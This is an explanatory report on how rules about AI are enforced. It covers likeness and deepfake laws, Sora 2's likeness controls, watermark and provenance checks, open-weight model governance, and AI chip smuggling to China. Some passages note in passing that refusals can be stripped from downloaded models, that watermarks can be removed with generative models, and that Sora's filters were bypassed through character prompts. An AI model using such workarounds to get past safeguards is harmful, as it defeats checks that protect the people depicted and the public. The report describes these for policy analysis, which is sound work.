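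Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly protects voices and allows a record company to sue on behalf of a singer under exclusive contract. It also makes toolmakers liable, but only if a tool's primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. That could cover an app that only clones singers, but probably not a general video generator, which has many other uses.

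The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a voice or face. It would protect all Americans, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), and in July it was awaiting a vote by the full Senate. Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts their maximum liability at $750,000 per work. The 2025 version also covered companies whose products are mainly for making unauthorized replicas.

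Section 230, which shields platforms from liability, makes an exception for intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity rights, so a victim's chance of winning against a platform depends partly on which court hears the case. The NO FAKES Act would settle the dispute by creating a federal intellectual property right in a person's likeness.

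Denmark plans to add a right to one's likeness to its copyright law, but has repeatedly postponed the start date. The draft in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) was to take effect on 31 March 2026, and a later version on 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October and hopes it will take effect around the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

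Under the Danish plan, anyone could object when someone shares a realistic imitation of them without consent. The earlier draft had no criminal penalty, so an injured person would have to sue for damages, as the law firm Lindahl explains in *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. Platforms would face most of the pressure. Once such imitations are illegal in Denmark, victims can report them under the EU's Digital Services Act, and regulators can fine a platform that ignores the reports. Denmark would rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one. But Kulturministeriet, the culture ministry, concedes that platforms would have to remove the content only in Denmark, so people elsewhere could still see it.

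Satire would stay legal. Someone turned a photo Stampe took of herself into a video in which she seemed to speak, and she found it intrusive even if its maker called it satire. She expects courts to decide where satire ends, but a platform that receives a complaint has to decide long before a court does.

### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, by invitation only, along with an app for sharing videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them supply their face and voice and choose who could use them. The rule was looser for characters from popular franchises, who could appear unless someone had blocked them (Newsio, 2025).

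Users still managed to generate videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of "Breaking Bad". The rule on characters may have helped them, since a request for Cranston's character could plausibly produce his face without mentioning his name. In OpenAI's tests before launch, its filters blocked 98.4% of test videos that combined sexual content with someone's likeness. The published results also cover violence, self-harm and several other categories, but not the unauthorized use of a likeness in an otherwise harmless video.

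OpenAI treated dead celebrities as historical figures and let users depict them without anyone's permission. Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the comedian Robin Williams spread quickly, and Williams's daughter publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. OpenAI then paused videos of King and let estates ask it to block others, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*.

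Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and Hollywood's big talent agencies publicly attacked Sora. One agency called such use of its clients' work and likenesses "exploitation, not innovation" (Michigan Public, 2025). On 20 October, 20 days after the launch, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and the agencies. In the statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret and noted that its policy had required consent from the start. So the company strengthened the filters behind an existing rule for living people, but offered only an opt-out for the dead. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, objects that this leaves individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse.

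Publicity rights probably help explain why OpenAI required consent from living people at launch. The law is a weaker explanation for what happened next, because no court ruled in those 20 days. The law also hadn't made OpenAI cautious about dead celebrities. OpenAI launched without asking their estates, although since January 2025 a California statute has required heirs' consent for many digital replicas in films and videos, with exceptions for parody and some other uses.

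Bargaining power also mattered, though indirectly. SAG-AFTRA won terms on digital replicas in the settlement of its 2023 strike, but that contract binds studios, not OpenAI. OpenAI did, however, want business from Hollywood. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, in a deal that excluded actors' faces and voices. Such a deal would have been harder to reach during a public fight with the actors' union. Bad publicity and the hope of deals seem the best explanation for how quickly OpenAI acted, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the threat of a lawsuit, because all three favored Cranston and the agencies.

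OpenAI later loosened these controls in one respect. By March 2026, users could animate photos of family and friends after attesting that these people had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos, but it relied on the user's statement instead of the subject's own opt-in. Users were therefore reporting their own compliance, like the self-employed Danes in the tax experiment.

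Sora closed on 26 April 2026 because it used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* also describes the closure as part of cuts to server-intensive projects, and reports that OpenAI may bring Sora back. Likenesses had little to do with the closure, though a court did force OpenAI to change the name of Sora's likeness feature while it was running. Cameo, a company that sells personal videos from celebrities, sued over its trademark, and in November 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the word "cameo". The feature became "characters".

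### How to find a copy

The fakes of Cranston were easy to notice because he is famous and Sora was in the news. For less prominent cases, a platform can search for the person's face, a hidden mark the generator left in the picture, or a signed record attached to the file.

YouTube began offering face matching to creators in its partner programme in October 2025. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. Software turns the face into a vector, as Clearview's does, and looks for similar ones in uploaded videos. The creator reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove them. Voice matching works similarly, using features of speech. Because the software examines the face or voice itself, it can still work after someone has copied, compressed or re-recorded a video, though heavy filters and poor picture quality make matches less reliable.

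Matching on this scale also produces false alarms. If a system compares one person's face with ten million new videos a day and wrongly reports a match in one of every million, that person gets ten false alarms a day. A correct match may also be a genuine interview, so someone has to watch the flagged videos, which an agency can pay an assistant to do.

An invisible watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to the pixels or sound. Google's SynthID makes changes too small for people to notice, and a dedicated detector looks for them. The pattern usually survives compression and moderate cropping, but a determined user can remove it. Zhao and colleagues showed in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024) that an attacker can remove the watermark by adding random noise to a picture and having another AI model clean it up, which leaves the picture looking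 almost the same. Visible marks are even easier to remove, and websites offered to erase Sora's within days of the launch.

A watermark also helps only people who can use the detector. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says the company had internal tools that could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy. Because outsiders couldn't use them, an actor who found a suspicious clip had to ask OpenAI whether Sora had made it.

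The signed record follows C2PA, a standard developed by a coalition of technology and media companies. The generator computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the picture or video changes. It puts the hash in a record with other facts, such as which tool made the file, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the picture or video, the hashes differ, and if someone has altered the record, the signature check fails.

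The record is much easier to lose than to forge. A screenshot does not include it, and many platforms discard it when they compress an upload. An intact record is good evidence that a file came from Sora, but viewers can't assume a video is real because it lacks one.

### How often the labels appear

Many generators do not mark their output. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible labelling of deepfakes in 18%. The study weights small apps and market leaders equally, so the share of all AI images that carry a mark could be considerably higher.

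Platforms also fail to label much of the AI-made media they receive. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled about 30% of them. That October the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its C2PA record intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was artificial, in a notice in its description. One video is a tiny sample, but missing provenance data cannot explain the other platforms' failure to label it.

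These results suggest that a public promise and easy detection are not enough to make companies comply. Google and Meta had joined C2PA's steering committee and said they would label AI content, and a journalist with a test account could check whether they did. OpenAI and Anthropic kept similar promises about robots.txt, possibly because website owners have their own pages to protect, while no specific person loses when a platform omits a label.

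The tests took place before labelling duties applied in the EU and California, so the missing labels were mostly broken promises and not violations of these laws.

| Place | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generators and platforms | Add visible labels and metadata; platforms check uploads | 1 September 2025 |
| EU | Generators | Add machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
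| EU | Organisations and professionals that publish deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Generators with over a million monthly users | Add hidden marks, offer a visible label and provide a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large platforms | Keep provenance data and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |

The wording of these rules will matter as much as the size of the fines. Labels often disappear at upload, so China and California also place a duty on platforms. The EU's AI Act places no such duty on them, although the Digital Services Act lists labelling among the steps very large platforms can take to reduce risks. The AI Act also exempts purely personal use, which would include many of the fans who made videos with Sora. A regulator could check platforms cheaply by repeating Indicator's test, so a small staff might be enough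 to enforce California's platform rule.

### People without an agent

Even when a video is labeled as fake, the person in it may still want it removed. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, learned by chance that their voices had been cloned when they heard a chatbot speaking in Lehrman's voice on a podcast. They sued Lovo, a company that sells AI voices, alleging that it had obtained their recordings through anonymous jobs on a freelancing site for $1,200 and $400. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims but allowed their claims under New York's likeness law to proceed. The law gave them a way to sue, but they might never have known they had a case if they hadn't heard the podcast.

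Enforcement is even harder for someone who does not sell their voice for a living. California's $750 minimum award would pay for only a few hours of a lawyer's time, although a winner can also recover legal fees. If one victim in a hundred noticed the copy, sued and won that minimum, the expected penalty would be $7.50 per violation before fees. A free reporting system like the one Denmark plans would help such people more than larger damages would, but only after they had found the copy.

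Automatic matching could find AI-made media that shows people's faces for them, and the main obstacle would then be privacy. A platform can search only for faces it has on file. To protect everyone the way YouTube protects its creators, it would need a face vector for everyone, which is close to what European regulators fined Clearview for building. Asking for consent would remove the main legal objection but leave out anyone who had never thought they needed protection.

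## Open-weight models after release

When Sora's users made fake videos of Bryan Cranston, OpenAI could strengthen the filters for everyone at once because Sora ran on servers OpenAI controlled. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that power by publishing the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own equipment.

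A developer can withdraw a model while it still controls access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from running the models.

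Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the model's built-in refusals. Doing so for one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The developer also has no record of how people use the model, because a copy running on someone else's computer need not send any data back. Enforcement of a rule about how people use such a model therefore usually fails at the first step, detecting a violation, unless the violator does something in public.

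Cloud companies have some control over who uses the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, and just holding them would take about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 therefore have to rent access from a cloud company, which can see who its customers are and turn them away. Many image models, by contrast, run on a good home computer.

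### Three months behind

Open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a broad index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

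These figures compare only public models, and the leading companies may have had stronger ones in private. The gap can also vary by skill. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete, working attacks on security flaws. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that the House report describes as having been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore give society a few months before people can download a similar model without the safeguard.

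### What the licences and the EU AI Act require

Many developers publish weights under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use as long as the user keeps the copyright notice. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence. Someone who uses R1 to run a scam commits a crime but does not break the licence, so DeepSeek would have no licence term to enforce.

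Other developers write their own terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires any company with more than 700 million users to get separate permission. It also forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and several other purposes. The user limit is far easier to enforce than the ban on these uses. Only a handful of companies have 700 million users, and they are all well known and have lawyers and money, whereas an intelligence agency can run Llama on its own computers without Meta knowing. Some Chinese developers have also begun requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

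No developer appears to have sued anyone for breaking an open-weight model's licence, and a developer that did might not win. A US appeals court held in 2008 that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright. But US copyright protects only works of human authorship, and a model's weights are produced by an automated process. If copyright does not cover the weights, the developer would have to rely on contract law, which is hard to use against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

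The EU's AI Act treats open models more leniently than closed ones. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that limits user numbers is not open-source, so Llama's licence would not qualify.

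The guidelines also say that someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the EU's AI Office would have no case under these provisions against someone who did it. Other laws, including criminal ones, could still apply to that person, but more staff at the AI Office would not close this gap.

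### Restrictions that disappear along the way

Models often pass through several hands before they reach the public, and licence terms can get lost on the way. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing them. They then found 136,375 repositories on GitHub, where programmers publish code, that used the more popular of these models.

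The researchers compared each model's licence with the licence of the repository that used it. In 35.5% of 362,424 cases, the repository's licence omitted restrictions in the model's licence, usually because the programmer had released the software under a permissive licence. Some models have licences written for AI, which often limit what people may do with the models. Only 0.4% of the repositories that used these models kept a licence of that kind.

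These numbers probably overstate how many programmers broke a licence. Many of these programs probably just download the model when someone runs them, and a programmer who never distributes a copy may have no duty to pass on its terms. The rate fell to 1.1% and 3.2% when the team applied two older sets of compatibility rules, but mainly because those rules were designed for ordinary software and miss the restrictions in AI licences. The study also doesn't show whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose.

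Many licence conflicts seem to result from carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that programmers could fix 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their own software. Some programmers may never have seen the model's licence terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no licence file with 93.4% of the 6,664 models it checked, although a model's web page may still name the licence. A warning from Hugging Face or GitHub might therefore do more good than a lawsuit.

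One comparison does fit the enforcement hypothesis. Copyleft licences require anyone who builds on a work to share the result on the same terms, and programmers have enforced them in court for about two decades. Copyleft licences survived in 25.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for AI licences. But they are older and better known, and many programmers choose them out of conviction, so the threat of a lawsuit may explain little of the difference.

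### Llama and the Chinese military

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering military intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two of their institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the team had started from an early version of Llama and trained it further on military dialogues. Researchers at a Chinese aviation company with military ties described using Llama to train strategies for electronic warfare, and another paper covered Llama's use in policing.

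Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized". It had unusually good evidence of a violation, with names, institutions and a written description of the work. But it could not switch off a copy of Llama in Beijing, and a US judgment against the academy would have been about as hard to collect as the Dutch fine against Clearview. The US government could do little more, because its export rules generally do not cover lawfully published technology.

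Reuters found these projects only because the researchers wrote about them. If a military unit had kept its work secret, Meta would have had nothing to notice, so the number of known cases is a poor measure of the number of violations.

It is also unclear how much ChatBIT helped the Chinese military. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and it used only 100,000 dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean", though Meta had an obvious interest in playing down the project. Meta objected more to this particular army than to military use in general. Three days after the Reuters report, the company said it would make Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors.

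The Chinese military now has strong domestic models to choose from, so even perfect enforcement of Llama's terms would deny it little. In procurement notices cited in the House report, it sought Zhipu's models in October 2024 and DeepSeek for use at a cyber training facility in July 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

Military researchers have also used closed models. For *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But OpenAI and Anthropic can look for suspicious accounts and close them, which isn't possible when someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware.

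### Civitai and the payment firms

After release, a rule can still work on websites that host models. Civitai is a popular site for sharing image models, including small add-ons that tune a larger model to depict one person. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, making such an add-on takes as few as 20 photos and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Nearly all of the models of real people that the study found were on Civitai under the tag "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Of some 2,000 models of real people that the study examined more closely, 96% depicted women. One person whom users had tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

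Civitai had the means to act sooner. All the celebrity models came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. The site also enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children well. The Oxford researchers found no models made for that purpose, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images.

Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its site but did not clearly prohibit models that could make such pictures of adults, so an uploader only had to choose modest examples. Hugging Face had a clearer rule, which banned anything published without the consent of the people shown. About 4% of the models the researchers checked there depicted real people, compared with 18% on Civitai, partly because on Civitai they counted only the type of add-on most often used for deepfakes. Even so, nearly 200 models on Hugging Face apparently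 broke its rule.

In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai lost its card processor, and within days it banned all models and images of real people, which it had not done on principle alone. It said the payment companies it hoped to work with next required the ban, and it also cited new deepfake laws. No court had found that Civitai had broken the law. The payment companies did not need proof of individual violations, and losing card payments would hurt such a site more than most fines.

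The ban could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful uses, cites a public list of Civitai mirrors and a guide from the rival site SeaArt to finding deleted Civitai models. A determined user can probably still find a model of a particular actress, but someone browsing Civitai out of curiosity is less likely to come across one. That may prevent a good deal of harm, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

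### Blocking DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as downloadable weights and through a free app. Governments began restricting the app within weeks. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads from February until April. Australia, Taiwan and several US states barred the app from government devices.

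DeepSeek was just as far from the Italian regulator as Clearview, but its app needed Apple and Google to reach Italian phones.

None of these measures removed the weights. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told US senators that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, although its cloud service was offering R1 to customers at the time. The two decisions were consistent because privacy regulators objected mainly to the app sending personal data to China. A copy of R1 on an American server does not have to send data there, so blocking the app was enough to address that objection.

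Other dangers remain when someone runs the weights elsewhere. In September and October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea's suspension of the DeepSeek app had addressed privacy and had ended more than a year earlier. Even a permanent ban on the app would not have stopped an attacker who did not need it.

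The United States has taken only partial measures against Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a combination of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen but says it uses Chinese models only through approved US providers. Reuters also found that the search function of a US government website used an Alibaba model.

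A disclosure rule would probably work for a company like Airbnb, which has a reputation to protect and employees who know which models it runs. It would be harder to enforce further down the supply chain, because a developer can rename a Chinese model and build it into another product, and the buyer may not know where it came from. Even if detection were easy, officials would have reasons for restraint. The models are cheap and popular, and Reuters' sources said new restrictions could anger both industry and Beijing.

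### The dispute over rules before release

Some experts want governments to set conditions before a developer publishes weights, because little control remains afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers, like any other AI company, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

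Before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The reduction may not last, because other people can train the model further. Moonshot made the model available to customers on its own service on 24 October and released the weights on 4 November. A regulator could require a similar interval and use it for testing.

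Opponents argue that such rules would take away much of what makes open models useful. An article in Just Security points out that universities, start-ups and smaller governments can adapt open models to local languages and laws without depending on an expensive supplier. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends spreading defensive AI tools widely and keeping a healthy mix of open and closed models.

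Open weights also make outside scrutiny easier. Researchers can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission, whereas a company that hosts its model can close researchers' accounts or change the model between tests. Maier noted that nobody outside Moonshot could check its benchmark results before it published its weights. A licensing system in the United States might also face a First Amendment challenge, although Vagle considers it unclear whether weights count as speech (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

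The hardest objection to answer is that US restrictions on publishing weights would not stop foreign releases. If US law had forbidden all American companies to publish weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been the most capable model anyone could download on 3 December. The ban would have removed Ergo, which was about three months further behind, and might have pushed more users towards Chinese models. This objection is weaker against modest testing requirements than against a ban, and it would be much weaker if an American company were about to publish the world's best model.

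The US government has few ways to stop Chinese developers from releasing open-weight models. In July, Uren (2026) expected it to add some of them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to them (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). By October, it had added none over the copying of American models. Zhipu, already on the list for other reasons, still released what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

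Governments can still prepare for releases they cannot prevent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of the release of an advanced Chinese model and set testing standards for cloud companies that host such models. The assessment would come too late to stop downloads, but it could help hospitals and banks decide which models to run and help defenders anticipate attacks.

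China's government is best placed to control the leading open-weight developers. It has jurisdiction over Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek and could stop them from publishing their next models. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. But the House report says that Chinese policy promotes an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Beijing would lose some of that influence if it withheld the weights.

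## Export controls on AI chips and the smuggling of chips to China

Nobody can recall the weights of a published model, but training a large one takes thousands of advanced chips, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. The California company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and a few manufacturers build them into servers. Since 2022 the US government has used this concentration of supply to limit what Chinese companies can buy. The government has advantages that most enforcers in the earlier cases lacked. Servers carry serial numbers, the manufacturer knows who first bought them, and offenders face up to 20 years in prison. Even so, smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China.

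The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports and investigates violations. Its main problem with AI chips is diversion, in which someone buys chips through normal channels and then moves them to a buyer or country that export law bars from receiving them.

### The rules since 2022

BIS has changed the controls often, and not always to make them stricter.

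| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and widens their scope |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
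| July 2025 | The US government lifts the H20 restriction |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS extends licensing to five more countries and limits remote access |

The latest rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. BIS chose these countries because it considers diversion a risk there. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

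The rule also covers chips that never enter China. Until November, a Chinese company could generally rent computing power in a foreign data centre legally, even if it could not import the chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, based on Nvidia's published specifications, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

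BIS could not stop such rentals while they were legal, however many inspectors it had. It can now, but it will need to know who the customers are. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a shell company that hides its parent.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers that Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer, builds around Nvidia chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* details the alleged scheme.

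Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to act as a front buyer by ordering servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. False documents then led Super Micro's compliance team to believe that Company-1 was the end user.

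Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Until the shipment to China, the paperwork described an ordinary sale by an American manufacturer to an Asian customer.

Prosecutors say the defendants also filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers for Super Micro's August 2025 audit of Company-1. They later staged some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, and another man using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun also lied to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

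Reports of the case often mention $2.5 billion, which is roughly what Company-1 paid for servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of Company-1's servers ended up in China, which would put the diverted total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. They give a specific figure only for a few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China.

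Only Sun has been convicted so far. He pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, and *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Fortune, 2026). Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

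Manufacturers are supposed to be the first to notice a suspicious order because they know their customers far better than officials do. That works less well when a senior insider wants the sale. Liaw ran business development, so if the allegations are true, the compliance team was checking orders that one of the company's founders had arranged. In a similar case, Taiwan's prosecutors in August indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, over forged export documents (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026)).

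### Megaspeed's missing chips

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth person to the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who is a fugitive, ordered servers through his own companies to hide that the real buyers were Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar.

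Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes an allegation that shows the limits of a company's internal checks. Super Micro had stopped selling to Megaspeed in about February 2025 because of compliance concerns. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers instead. Because the hold applied only to Megaspeed, ordering through another company could avoid it.

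Megaspeed is suspect partly because many of its chips seem to be missing. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that some of Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. Neither finding proves that the other 50,000 or so chips went to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Nvidia's chief executive told Congress in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips.

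Prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases. In October they charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* concerns an alleged plan to ship chips through Thailand.

### Estimating what nobody has caught

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of the total computing capacity smuggled to China. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so one newer B200 chip counts for more than one H100. Indictments and news investigations describe diverted or missing chips totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

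Two cases make up nearly all of that number. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 chips and Megaspeed for 111,000, leaving 30,000 for all the others. The count could fall sharply if a court acquits Liaw in the Super Micro case, or if Megaspeed's chips are found in a warehouse in Malaysia.

Estimating the total from the known cases requires guessing the detection rate. Dividing 282,000 by three possible rates shows how much the estimate depends on that guess.

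| Share of diversion detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 350,000 |

Epoch AI considers 25% the most likely rate, but its estimate from this method is about 530,000, half of what the table gives for that rate. The estimate is lower mainly because Epoch AI discounts the 282,000. It assumes that Super Micro's buyers diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion, allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing, and then subtracts roughly another 20% for false or exaggerated reports.

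A rough version of the calculation gives a similar answer. Three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest add up to about 191,000. Subtracting 20% gives 153,000, and dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch's researchers ran thousands of such calculations with different values for each uncertain number, which is why they report a range.

The second method uses data on sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal. They advertise openly, and reporters have counted them and asked about their orders. The method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one probably sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese sellers are easier to observe than smugglers in Malaysia, but US officials have no jurisdiction over them.

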